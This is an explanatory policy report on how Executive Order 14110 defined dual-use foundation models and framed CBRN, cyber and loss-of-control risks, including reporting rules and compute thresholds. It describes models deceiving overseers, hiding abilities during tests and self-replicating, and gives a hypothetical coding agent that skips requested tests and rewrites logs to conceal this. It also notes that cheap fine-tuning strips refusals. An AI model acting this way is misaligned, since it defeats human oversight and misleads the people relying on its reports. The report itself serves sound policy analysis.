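# How Executive Order 14110 and its agency reports framed AI chemical, biological and cyber misuse

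## The 2023 order and where its list of dangers came from

Executive Order 14110 was a US presidential directive on artificial intelligence that Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and Donald Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. Its subjects include visas for researchers, patents and workplace surveillance, but several of its security provisions depend on one new category, the "dual-use foundation model". Section 3(k) gives three examples of the dangers such a model might pose: it might help non-experts get chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, enable powerful cyber attacks, or evade human control through deception.

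An executive order tells federal agencies what to do, by when, and how to use powers they already hold. It cannot make new law or spend money Congress has not granted, and a later president can cancel it with a signature. To impose a duty on private companies, a president needs a statute that already allows it. The Biden White House used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supply for national defence, to require reports from AI developers. It based its rules for cloud-computing firms on emergency economic powers, and in *House Document 118-75* Biden told Congress that malicious cyber activity remained a national emergency. The order's wording also reflects the limits on presidential power. The Energy Department had to carry out its testing plan only as far as the law and available funds allowed. The order's definition of an agency excluded independent regulatory agencies,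 so the White House could only encourage them.

### Terms

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) follows earlier research in defining a foundation model as an AI model trained on broad data and adaptable to many different tasks. Large language models are the most familiar example. In training, they repeatedly predict the next fragment of a text. The text itself contains the right answer, so nobody has to label the data (this is called "self-supervision"). The finished model can draft a letter, debug a program or answer a chemistry question, though its developer did not choose those abilities individually. Days after the order was signed, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a Washington think tank, published an expert comment that treats "dual-use foundation model" as the order's name for highly capable general-purpose models such as GPT-4.

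In arms control and export control, the older term "dual-use" describes goods, materials and know-how with both civilian and military uses. A centrifuge, for example, can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. Officials in that field work largely from lists of controlled items. A foundation model fits badly on such a list because a student and an attacker can use the same model, and the order defined "dual-use foundation models" by what they can do. CBRN is also a security term. Its "R", for radiological, refers to spreading radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.

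Uplift is how much better someone does at a harmful task with a model than with other available means, such as a search engine or a textbook. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 10 novices in 100 complete a laboratory step with the internet alone, and 15 in 100 do so when they also have a model. The uplift is 5 people in 100. Testing whether the model answers questions about the step correctly would not measure this uplift. Anderljung and colleagues count a capability as dangerous only if access to the model significantly raises the risk above what it would be without the model.

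Red-teaming is structured adversarial testing, in which people try to make a system misbehave and record what worked. The order's definition covers harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and the potential for misuse. A red team can show that a model will produce a dangerous answer, but that does not establish uplift, which is how much the answer would help someone cause harm.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The order's reporting duty provisionally applied above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23, a thousand times fewer, for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of large computing clusters had a separate duty that applied from a speed of 10^20 operations per second, at which a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*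 counts two complementary definitions of "dual-use foundation model" in the order. Compute is a practical measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts. But Anderljung and colleagues point out that better algorithms produce more capable models from the same number of operations every year, which allows increasingly capable models to fall below a fixed threshold. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, still calls compute a workable proxy, though he wants definitions that follow capability.

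### Who had to do what

The order's misuse provisions are the definition in section 3(k) and five subsections of section 4. Section 4.1 covers testing guidelines and tools, 4.2 reports from developers and cloud firms, 4.3 critical infrastructure and government networks, 4.4 CBRN threats and made-to-order DNA, and 4.6 models whose weights (their numerical parameters) anyone can download.

| Section | Agency | Task | Deadline |
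|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1(a) | Commerce, through its standards institute NIST | Guidelines for red-teaming; first work on benchmarks for cyber and biological capabilities | 26 July 2024 |
| 4.1(b) | Energy | A plan for tools to test models for nuclear, biological, chemical and infrastructure threats | 26 July 2024 |
| 4.2(a) | Commerce | Require developers to report training runs, weight security and red-team results | 28 January 2024 |
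| 4.2(c) | Commerce | Propose a rule making cloud firms report foreign customers' large training runs | 28 January 2024 |
| 4.3(a) | Agencies overseeing critical infrastructure | Assess AI risks in each sector and send the results to Homeland Security | 28 January 2024, then yearly |
| 4.3(b) | Defense; Homeland Security | Pilot projects using AI to find and fix flaws in government software | 27 April 2024 |
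| 4.4(a) | Homeland Security | Evaluate AI misuse for CBRN threats and report to the president | 27 April 2024 |
| 4.4(a) | Defense | Contract with the National Academies for a biosecurity study | 27 February 2024 |
| 4.4(b) | White House science office (OSTP) | A framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA | 27 April 2024 |
| 4.6 | Commerce | Consult the public on open-weight models and report to the president | 26 July 2024 |

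Two of the three dangers have agencies attached to them here. Evasion of human control has none of its own.

Section 4.2(a) came closer than anything else in the order to regulating AI developers, but it only required them to inform the government. Anderljung and Korinek (2024) welcomed this requirement in *Frontier AI Regulation*, an essay with the same main title as the 2023 paper. They added that it was unclear what, if anything, the government could do if Commerce learned that a company was about to release a significantly dangerous model without adequate safeguards.

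### Where the dangers came from

None of the three dangers was new in October 2023. On 21 July that year, as ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) records, the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The text, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), commits the companies to internal and external red-teaming with significant attention to five areas:

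- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as lower barriers to making or using weapons
- cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws
- tool use, including control of physical systems
- self-replication, meaning a model's capacity to copy itself
- societal risks such as bias and discrimination

The promises covered only generative models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies intended to keep them until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. Eight more companies joined in September. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the text for this second group, keeps the five areas but asks companies to consider them only where relevant to a model's capabilities and use, which is a reasonable qualification for a signatory like Adobe.

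Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) had published a longer list in May. Their paper, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, named nine dangerous capabilities that developers should test for. It defined extreme risks as those that could cause damage on the scale of tens of thousands of lives or hundreds of billions of dollars, or comparable social and political disruption. They thought such harm could come from people misusing a model or from "misalignment", in which a model uses its abilities harmfully without being asked to. Most of the nine capabilities would help an attacker, but a few, such as situational awareness (the ability to tell whether it is being trained, tested or used), would mainly help a misaligned model.

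Anderljung and colleagues wrote for regulators, and their list is shorter: weapons design by non-experts, personalised disinformation, offensive cyber capabilities and evasion of human control. They presented these as possibilities and wrote that no foundation model then in use appeared to have such abilities at a dangerous level. One of their main pieces of evidence came from a specialised drug-discovery program, which returned more than 40,000 candidates when researchers set it to look for toxic molecules. The paper left such narrow models to other, more targeted rules. The White House, by contrast, covered some of them by setting a lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological data.

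The table follows each item into the order.

| Danger | White House, July 2023 | Shevlane and colleagues | Anderljung and colleagues | Place in the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and similar weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3(k), with nuclear weapons added; 4.4 |
| Cyber attack | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3(k); 4.2; 4.3 |
| Deception that defeats human control | No | Yes | Yes | 3(k) |
| Self-replication | Yes | Yes | No | Interim test list in 4.2(a) |
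| Tool use, control of physical systems | Yes | No | No | Interim test list in 4.2(a), reworded |
| Persuasion or disinformation | No | Yes | Yes | Dropped from the dangers; 4.5 deals with labelling AI-made content |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | No | No | Dropped from the dangers; civil-rights policy in section 2 |
| Political strategy, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness | No | Yes | No | Dropped |

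The order has two lists of dangers, which seem to come from different sources. One is the "interim test list" in section 4.2(a). Until NIST issued its red-teaming guidance, that section required developers to report any tests they had run on four subjects: biological weapons in the hands of non-state actors, software vulnerabilities and exploits, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. These are the first four areas of the July commitments, in the same sequence, with the first narrowed to biology. The list omits only the commitments' last area, societal risks.

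The list in 3(k) looks more like the Anderljung paper than the commitments. Its third item differs by only a few words from the paper's "Evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation". Its first item seems to combine the two sources, taking the non-expert who designs and synthesises a weapon from the paper and the lowered barrier to entry from the commitments.

Much of the link between the voluntary commitments and the order is documented. The same White House negotiated the commitments and issued the order. In September 2023, its *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments a "bridge to government action" and announced that an executive order was in preparation. Section 4.2(a) also lists its items in the same sequence as the July commitments. Together, this evidence makes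 it very likely that the drafters of 4.2(a) had the July text in front of them.

The two papers resemble the order, and the people involved belonged to a small, overlapping group. Seven people are authors of both papers, and the author lists include staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, four of the seven companies that signed the White House commitments in July. That same month CNAS (2023), with which Anderljung and one co-author were affiliated, advised the White House science office that the main national security risks would lie in dual-use science, cyber operations, and deception or persuasion operations. These connections make shared phrasing unsurprising, but they do not show that a drafter copied anything. "Frontier AI Regulation" first appeared in July 2023 but was still being revised on 7 November, eight days after Biden signed the order, so the revised text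 cannot show which document used a phrase first. In January 2024, Anderljung and Korinek wrote that their paper had introduced the term "frontier" AI models, and they discussed the order as Biden's.

The only account of outside drafting concerns RAND, a research organisation that works extensively for the US government. In September 2024 the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) demanded that RAND explain its part in the order. His letter cites Politico's reporting that RAND staff gave the White House substantial written drafts, mainly for section 4. It also includes RAND's narrower account, that it had offered initial recommendations for some provisions. The letter is partisan (it accuses the administration of using AI safety as a pretext for censorship), and it relays the press account second-hand. Even if that account is accurate, it mainly links RAND to section 4,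 which contains the interim test list. The three dangers are listed in section 3(k), and nobody has named their author.

### Timeline

- **July 2023:** Anderljung and colleagues publish *Frontier AI Regulation*.
- **21 July 2023:** The White House announces the voluntary commitments of seven companies.
- **12 September 2023:** Eight more companies sign a slightly looser version.
- **30 October 2023:** Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
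- **29 January 2024:** The White House reports every 90-day task complete, including compulsory reports from developers; the tracker kept by Stanford HAI, a university institute, rates the developer reports "in progress", partly because Commerce had not disclosed which companies had to file.
- **29 April 2024:** NIST publishes drafts on managing generative AI risks and on secure software development for dual-use foundation models.
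- **July 2024:** The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of Commerce, finds too little evidence to justify restricting open model weights.
- **13 September 2024:** The Senate Commerce Committee's senior Republican writes to RAND.
- **October 2024:** Biden issues the national security memorandum that section 4.8 had called for, which CNAS (2024) published with experts' comments.
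- **20 January 2025:** Trump revokes the order.
- **2 June 2026:** Trump signs Executive Order 14409, under which, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), agencies must set up a voluntary scheme for government access to models before release; Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* adds a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities.

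## The definition of a dual-use foundation model, clause by clause

Section 3(k) of the order consists of a long sentence and a short one. The long sentence joins five conditions with "and", so a model has to meet all of them. It must:

- be "trained on broad data"
- use self-supervision, "generally"
- have "at least tens of billions of parameters"
- be "applicable across a wide range of contexts"
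- perform at a high level, or be easy to modify so that it does, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or public health or safety

The first four conditions describe how developers built the model and how general it is. Only the fifth concerns danger, and it gives weapons, cyber attack and evasion of human control as examples. Under the definition's final sentence, a model that meets these conditions qualifies whether or not it has safeguards.

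### Data, size and generality

Three of the descriptive conditions go back to the Stanford researchers who introduced the term "foundation model" in 2021, and whose definition Anderljung and colleagues adopted. The order adds a minimum size.

Most foundation models learn through self-supervision, but the word "generally" means that a model that learned differently could still qualify. The order does not define "broad" data. A model trained on most of the public web clearly meets this condition, and one trained only on protein sequences almost certainly does not. A model trained on every chemistry paper ever published is harder to classify.

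The size condition, "tens of billions" of parameters (the model's weights), is ambiguous. In ordinary English, the phrase means at least about 20 billion. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the Commerce Department's report on open-weight models, sets the minimum at 10 billion. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) also lists the order's requirement as more than 10 billion. A model with 12 billion parameters therefore meets the size condition only on NTIA's reading.

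"A wide range of contexts" excludes specialised models, though the order does not define how specialised. Schuett, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit in Oxford, commented on draft guidance from NIST in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. They proposed that NIST exclude models that handle only images. They also counted at least 180 publicly released models with tens of billions of parameters and self-supervised training, or about 120 without narrow models such as those trained only on biological sequences. In their view few of these, if any, presented serious risks. The descriptive conditions therefore cover many mostly harmless models, and the capability condition has to separate these from the dangerous ones.

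### Performance at dangerous tasks

LawAI describes this condition as a capability threshold combined with a risk threshold. The model has to be good at something seriously dangerous. The order lists kinds of risk but, unlike Shevlane and colleagues, doesn't specify how much harm is required.

A model qualifies if it "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" the dangerous performance. Paul Scharre explained the second half of that phrase in CNAS's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023). Training a foundation model can cost tens of millions of dollars, but a few hundred dollars of extra training is often enough to remove the refusals that companies train into it. A model also meets the definition if someone could easily fine-tune it (continue its training on a smaller, specialised set of data) to give it a dangerous ability it never had.

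What counts as modifying the model is less clear. The order defines an "AI model" as a component of an information system, and an "AI system" as any software, hardware or tool that operates using AI. Connecting a model to a web browser and a program for running code creates a new system without changing the weights. On a strict reading, this does not modify the model, even if the new system can do far more than the model alone.

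The closing sentence on safeguards overlaps with "easily modified", but it matters most for closed models. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, so its refusals would do little to keep it outside the definition even without the closing sentence. Customers who reach a model only through a company's servers cannot change its weights directly, and the company can also screen what they type. The closing sentence rules out the argument such a company might otherwise make, that its product, as sold, exhibits nothing dangerous. In *Lineage Entries* (Lenhart, Adams and colleagues), part of Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time AI 2026* (2026), Ranjit Singh calls the definition indifferent to the developer's stated intentions as well.

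A developer could avoid the definition by weakening a model's unsafe ability before release. The closing sentence concerns safeguards that stop people from using an ability the model has, so a model that lacked the dangerous knowledge would fall outside the definition unless someone could easily teach it that knowledge again. NTIA mentions weakening the ability as a possible protection for open-weight models, but adds that researchers know little about how well different safeguards work.

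The order's "could" is also narrower than the one in *Frontier AI Regulation*. *Frontier AI Regulation* deliberately covers models that could turn out to have dangerous capabilities, because many of its proposed rules would apply before anyone knew whether a model had them. Under 3(k), an untested model meets the definition only if it already has the ability or is a small modification away from it, which nobody yet knows. The reporting provision in section 4.2 accounts for this uncertainty by covering companies that develop "potential" dual-use foundation models.

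### What the three examples cover

The definition introduces the three dangers with "such as by", so they are examples, not a complete list. A model that was very good at planning the physical sabotage of power grids could qualify without matching any of them. So could one that ran disinformation campaigns, if the campaigns posed a serious enough risk to security. Officials still tended to work from the examples. NTIA's discussion of the public safety risks of open models, for instance, covers only the weapons and cyber clauses.

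| | Weapons | Cyber attack | Evasion of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Non-experts | Nobody specified | The model |
| What they do | Design, synthesise, acquire or use a CBRN weapon | Find and exploit software flaws automatically | Escape control or oversight by deceiving people or hiding information |
| Against whom | Nobody specified | "a wide range of potential targets" | The people who control or oversee the model |
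| What a test would have to measure | How far the model lowers the barrier | How powerful and automated the attacks are, and how many kinds of target they work on | Whether the model can defeat oversight |

Of the three clauses, only the weapons clause implies a comparison. A barrier can only be lowered relative to where it stood before, so the natural test is to measure uplift. The clause requires the model to lower the barrier "substantially", but the order gives no figure, so people could reasonably disagree about whether five extra successes per 100 novices are enough.

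The clause also joins four activities with "or", so help with any one of them might count, even if the others remain just as hard. NTIA points out that information about design may not be the highest barrier, since someone still needs expertise and laboratory equipment to make the pathogen, toxin or chemical agent. A model that made design easy but didn't help with production would lower one barrier, but it is arguable whether it would lower "the barrier of entry" to weapons.

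The weapons clause does not mention help to experts. A model that enabled a trained virologist to make a virus spread more easily, but was useless to a beginner, would not match the clause's example. It could qualify only through the definition's general words about serious risks to security or public health. The interim test list in section 4.2(a) instead concerns biological weapons in the hands of "non-state actors", whatever their expertise. Help to a terrorist group's microbiologist therefore falls under the test list but not the weapons clause, while help to a novice in a government weapons programme falls under the weapons clause but not the test list.

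The cyber clause does not limit who the attacker is or how skilled they are. A model that helped only professional hackers could qualify, whether they worked for a criminal gang or a foreign army. The clause does limit the method to automated "vulnerability discovery and exploitation". Vulnerability discovery means finding a flaw in software, and exploitation means using the flaw to make the software do something its owner would not allow. Defenders also need to find flaws so they can repair them.

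The cyber clause's focus on software flaws excludes some common attacks. A model that writes convincing phishing emails to steal passwords may be very useful to criminals, but it exploits the recipients' trust and needs no software flaw. NTIA thought open models might help attackers most with this kind of deception in the near term, beyond what they could already do. The clause also doesn't require a comparison with existing tools. NTIA notes that attack software such as Metasploit is already free online, so a model could meet the clause while adding little to what attackers can do.

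The third clause concerns a model "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight", without specifying who does the evading. It probably derives from a nearly identical item in Anderljung and colleagues, who explain it as the possibility that future systems develop both the ability and the propensity to deceive their users, which would make them extremely hard to control. On that reading, the danger is the model's own behaviour, even without a malicious user. However, the order omits propensity. Because 3(k) is about performance at tasks, a model that could deceive its overseers would qualify even if it never did so.

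A model that is good at deception might hide this ability during a test, a problem that usually doesn't arise in testing for the other two. Stan Adams raises the same worry in his contribution to *Lineage Entries*, where he discusses European guidance that assumes a model's abilities will be apparent when it reaches the market. The order contains no method for dealing with the problem.

In November 2023 Scharre called all three dangers "somewhat speculative". He added that the best models already showed early signs of the relevant abilities.

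### Three invented models

A chatbot with 70 billion parameters that was trained to refuse dangerous requests, and whose weights were then published, meets the four descriptive conditions. Its refusals do not exclude it, because anyone can download the weights and train the refusals away, and because the definition's closing sentence disregards safeguards.

Whether a model meets the definition once its refusals are removed depends on the terms "substantially" and "high levels of performance". If the model can only repeat what a chemistry student would find in a library, it does not lower the barrier "substantially" and falls outside the definition, unless a little more training would change that. It probably meets the definition if it can diagnose a novice's failed experiment and novices who use it complete steps they otherwise could not.

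The protein model has 7 billion parameters, and its developer trained it only on protein sequences. It is a biological design tool, a model that biologists use to predict or design molecules. Even if it designed new toxins better than any other tool, it would fall outside the definition. The definition joins its conditions with "and", so failing any one of them excludes a model. This model is too small on either reading of "tens of billions", and its training data and uses are too narrow.

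The words "easily modified" apply only to dangerous performance, so they do not bring the protein model within the definition. A version three times the size would meet the size condition but still fail the other two. Even without these conditions, the model might not match the weapons clause, because that clause concerns non-experts and the model's main users would probably be trained biologists. Its developer could still have to report under the order's separate compute threshold for biological models.

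The third model is a coding agent with 400 billion parameters. Its developer trained it on general text and a lot of code, and it writes and runs programs for customers who access it through the developer's servers. The developer blocks requests for help with hacking. People use software almost everywhere, so the agent probably meets the condition that a model be applicable across a wide range of contexts, though a lawyer could argue that programming is a single context.

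The outcome then depends on the cyber clause:

- If the agent finds flaws but cannot turn them into working attacks, "discovery and exploitation" keeps it out of the example.
- If it can do both, but only on one obscure make of router, it fails on "a wide range of potential targets".
- If it can do both across common browsers, operating systems and factory controllers, it qualifies, whoever its customers are and whatever requests the developer blocks.

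The agent could also fall under the third clause without any attacker. For example, it might skip the tests its users asked for and rewrite the logs to hide this. One crude instance would not establish "high levels of performance" at evading oversight. The label would fit much better if the agent could do this reliably while people were watching for it.

### Criticism and the case for loose wording

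Much of the criticism concerns words the order leaves undefined. Schuett and colleagues thought the meaning of "high levels of performance" on seriously risky tasks was the most important uncertainty for developers, and that some companies might be too cautious as a result. LawAI makes the related point that anyone with the records can count the operations in a training run, but nobody can determine with the same certainty whether a model performs at a high level on a dangerous task. Developers also usually can't test for this until training is over, so the definition gives them little guidance while they are planning a model.

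"Easily" is also unclear because the order does not specify who would modify the model. A few hundred dollars of training is easy for almost anyone with the weights and some skill. For a closed model, how easy modification is depends on whether the person doing it is the developer, a paying customer or a thief who has copied the weights.

The size floor has a different weakness, because it can exclude a model that everyone agrees is dangerous. NTIA acknowledged that many highly capable open-weight models had fewer than 10 billion parameters. Better designs and training methods let small models match what once took larger ones, and NTIA thought this trend might accelerate. A model with a dangerous ability could therefore fall outside the definition because developers had learned to fit that ability into a smaller model, which is also cheaper to run. For this reason, NTIA wanted the discussion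 to include sufficiently capable biological design tools of any size, and Schuett and colleagues suggested that parts of NIST's guidance might also suit such tools.

In its *FLI Response to NIST* (February 2024), the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, proposed replacing the "and" before the capability condition with "or". A small or specialised model, such as the protein model, would then qualify on its dangerous abilities alone. But every large, general model would also qualify, however harmless, which would mean about 120 models by Schuett and colleagues' estimate. The institute accepted this consequence, arguing that such models often have abilities that a first inspection does not reveal. That is a fair reason to test them, but a weak reason to give them all the same label as a model proven dangerous. Deleting the conditions on size and breadth would have covered the protein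 model without also covering large models that are harmless.

The International Center for Law & Economics objected to the term "dual-use". It argued that virtually any tool has both harmless and harmful uses, so the term means almost nothing as a basis for regulation, and that the definition implies the models it covers are harmful. This is unconvincing as a reading of 3(k), because the capability condition exists to separate dangerous models from merely useful ones.

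NTIA seems to have applied the term "dual-use foundation model" according to a model's size and generality, with little attention to the capability condition. It called Mixtral 8x7b, Mistral AI's open-weight model, a dual-use foundation model. Yet in the same report, NTIA found that no current model gave people more help with CBRN weapons than open sources on the internet did, and said the extra cyber risk from open models was unclear.

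Other critics thought the definition covered too few kinds of harm. According to Singh, rights, labour and digital justice groups complained that the order had built its most concrete category of model around national security and left surveillance and discrimination to weaker provisions. Groups concerned with catastrophic risks welcomed the definition. Companies mostly considered it manageable because they already ran similar tests, but they worried about how much sensitive technical information they would have to hand over.

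Some who found the wording unclear did not want to remove all the vagueness. Schuett and colleagues argued that some ambiguity should stay because it reflects real uncertainty about which models pose serious risks. They wanted NIST to make the clear cases explicit, for example by including any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anderljung and colleagues had conceded that their own definition was too imprecise for regulators to use. Vivek Chilukuri, in his comments for CNAS on the order's guiding principles, accepted ambiguity in exchange for rules that go out of date more slowly than fixed technical thresholds. The Center for Data Innovation likewise wants definitions of frontier models to change as capabilities and efficiency improve.

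A fixed computing threshold can become outdated, as happened with American export controls on supercomputers. In the 1990s and early 2000s, LawAI recounts, the rules defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. The measure itself eventually became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

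The definition's loose wording is tolerable in section 3(k) itself, which imposes no duty. It is also tolerable for the reporting duty, because the White House told the Commerce Department to set technical conditions and keep them up to date. NIST's draft guidance on misuse used the order's definition, and NIST's glossary entry *dual-use foundation model* has the same wording. But a developer that wanted to follow the guidance had to decide for itself what "high levels of performance" meant.

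## How the Commerce Department applied the definition

Three parts of the Commerce Department used the term "dual-use foundation model". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also administers export controls, collected reports from AI developers. NTIA studied open-weight models. NIST used the term in AI 800-1, its draft guidance on misuse. Only BIS could compel companies to do anything, and it could only require them to provide information.

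### What developers had to report

In section 4.2(a) the White House told Commerce to require regular reports from companies that were developing "potential" dual-use foundation models, or had shown that they intended to. The reports had to cover:

- current and planned training, and how the company protected it against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company protected those
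- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done in response

Anyone with a large computing cluster also had to report where it was and how powerful it was.

Much of this concerns sabotage and the theft of model weights, which would let someone run a closed model without its developer's safeguards. Only the red-team results bear directly on what a model can do, and the duty to report them was weak. Companies had to share the results of tests they had run but did not have to run any, so a developer that never tested whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon had nothing to report about that risk.

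The Defense Production Act lets the president demand information from any person, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Commerce therefore had to present its questions as questions about industry. In a proposed rule of September 2024, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024), it argued that arms manufacturers would need these models, so the government had to know who was building them, whether they were reliable and whether they could withstand cyber attack. It raised misuse last, arguing that foreign adversaries or non-state actors might use the models to develop weapons and that the government had to prepare the defence industry for that.

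This is an indirect reason to ask a software company about biological weapons, but it is plausible under the Act, which defines national defence to include homeland security.

BIS sent the first compulsory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The Act forbids officials to publish the answers unless the president decides that secrecy would harm the national defence, so outsiders could not check what the companies had tested or found.

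### The interim test list

The interim test list, which applied until NIST issued its red-teaming guidance, only partly matches the three dangers in 3(k).

| Subject | Definition in 3(k) | Interim test list in 4.2(a) |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; help to non-experts; barrier "substantially" lower | Biological only; help to non-state actors; any lowering of the barrier |
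| Cyber | Powerful attacks, automated, against many kinds of target | Finding software flaws and developing exploits |
| Evasion of human control | Through deception or obfuscation | Not listed |
| Use of tools to influence real or virtual events | Not listed | Listed |
| Self-replication or propagation | Not listed | Listed |

The test list omitted chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. If a company's red team found that its model could guide a beginner through making a nerve agent, the list did not require the company to report it. The White House gave no reason. It had assigned the Energy Department tools for testing nuclear and chemical threats, and elsewhere in the order it had asked for a particular focus on biological weapons, so the drafters may have thought the other weapons were covered or less urgent. The list was a minimum, and Commerce could ask for more.

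The list is broader than the definition on cyber attacks. A model that found one flaw in one program would fall far short of 3(k), but a company that had tested for that ability would still have had to report the result. This suits a reporting duty, since officials would want to know about an ability before it became powerful.

The last two subjects in the table are somewhat related to evading control, because a model that can copy itself to another computer is harder to shut down and one that can operate software has more ways to act. But neither test would show whether a model deceives its overseers. A model might copy itself openly because a tester told it to, and a model that can't copy itself might still falsify its logs.

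### The computing thresholds

Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, section 4.2(b) applied provisional thresholds of 10^26 operations for models in general, 10^23 operations for models trained "primarily" on biological sequences, and 10^20 operations per second for clusters. A cluster counted only if it was in a single data centre and had internal connections faster than 100 gigabits per second.

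The time a cluster needs to reach a threshold is the number of operations divided by its speed. For a cluster of exactly the reportable size, running at its theoretical maximum:

- 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days
- 10^23 ÷ 10^20 = 10^3 seconds, or about 17 minutes

Real training is slower because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. If the cluster ran at 40 per cent of its maximum speed (a figure chosen for illustration), the first run would take about 29 days and the second about 42 minutes.

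A biology laboratory can cross the lower threshold with a much smaller cluster. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* describes xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model that researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap trained on 768 Nvidia A100 chips between 18 January and 30 June 2023. The training took about 6 × 10^23 operations, six times the biological threshold. Over 163 days, that averages about 4 × 10^16 operations per second, less than a two-thousandth of the reportable speed for a cluster. A reportable cluster could in theory have finished the training in 100 minutes.

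### Biology models that crossed the threshold

The biological threshold covers models that 3(k) leaves out. At least three real models show this.

| Model | Parameters | Training operations | Why it falls outside 3(k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 100 billion | About 6 × 10^23 | Data and uses too narrow |
| ESM3, largest version | 98 billion | About 10^24 | Data and uses too narrow |
| ESMC 6B | 6 billion | 2.37 × 10^23 | Too small, and data and uses too narrow |

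EvolutionaryScale gives the figures for ESM3, its model for generating proteins. The figures for ESMC 6B come from *ESMC*, the page where Biohub now publishes the weights. ESMC 6B is the clearest case because it is below the minimum size on any reading of "tens of billions", yet its training used more than twice the threshold number of operations. It closely resembles the hypothetical 7-billion-parameter protein model discussed earlier. The ESMC family probably dates from when the order was in force, since EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esmc-600m-2024-12* (2024), which covers a smaller model in the family, already mentions scaling up to 6 billion parameters.

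Even when such a model exceeded the threshold, it is not certain that its developer legally had to report. Section 4.2(a) is about "potential dual-use foundation models", and a protein model is unlikely to become one. Section 4.2(b), however, applies the duty to "any model" over the thresholds. The reading based on Section 4.2(b) is better, because a model trained primarily on biological sequences almost never meets the "broad data" condition. If the duty covered only potential dual-use foundation models, the biological threshold would apply to almost nothing, and the White House would have had no reason to write it. xTrimoPGLM-100B also came from a university and a company in China, which an American reporting duty could not easily reach.

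Officials in the department also disagreed about how narrow a biology model has to be to fall outside the definition, and they could not settle the question from the text. NTIA thought that Evo, a biological design tool that works with proteins, DNA and RNA, seemed to meet most of the requirements in 3(k), though this is a generous reading of the word "broad".

The word "primarily" excludes models trained on some biological data but mostly on other material. Galactica-120B, a language model whose training took more than 10^23 operations, learned partly from databases of proteins and genes. Most of its data was ordinary text, so Epoch AI concludes that it probably fell outside the biological threshold. A larger general model, trained with 10^25 operations, typically learns from around ten trillion fragments of text. Its developer could include all of the roughly 7 billion known protein sequences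 without making the data primarily biological. Such a model might match or beat a specialised one at biology without meeting either threshold.

### Compute as a stand-in for danger

Supporters of counting operations argue that compute gives officials a quick way to decide whose models to examine. Nobody in this dispute claims that a large number of operations is itself dangerous. NTIA accepted compute as a rough estimate of capability and a first step in picking out models that deserve scrutiny. The thresholds also exclude small firms. In September 2024, BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters, all of them well-resourced technology companies.

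BIS also wrote that the minimum threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". So for roughly the order's first year, the threshold for general models covered almost nothing on the market. It probably didn't cover even GPT-4, which CNAS had treated as a typical dual-use foundation model. A threshold aimed at the next generation can reasonably cover no models at first, but the government therefore learned little from the reporting duty about the models people were already using.

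*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls compute an imperfect proxy for risk because some high-compute models may be of little concern and some low-compute models may be dangerous. Better algorithms also weaken any fixed threshold over time, as Anderljung and colleagues had warned.

NTIA's best-known example of this kind of drift is Meta's Llama 3 8B. It has too few parameters to meet the definition in section 3(k), but on several benchmarks it outperforms the older Llama 2 70B, which has enough. The comparison is strong evidence against a threshold based on parameters but weaker evidence against one based on training compute, because a developer can train a small model on more data and use as much compute as a large model needed.

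The objection is more serious in biology. According to Epoch AI, the leading protein language models, which learn from sequences much as chatbots learn from text, use about ten times as much training compute as specialised protein models such as AlphaFold. Epoch AI's *Expanding Our Analysis of Biological AI Models* identifies a small class of models that predict the properties of pathogens, such as how easily a virus spreads, as particularly relevant to biosecurity. A compute threshold is more likely to catch a large, general protein model than a small one built for the task that worries people. It also does not account for the content of the training data. Two protein models trained with the same number of operations would be treated alike even if one developer had removed every viral protein from the data and the other had sought them out.

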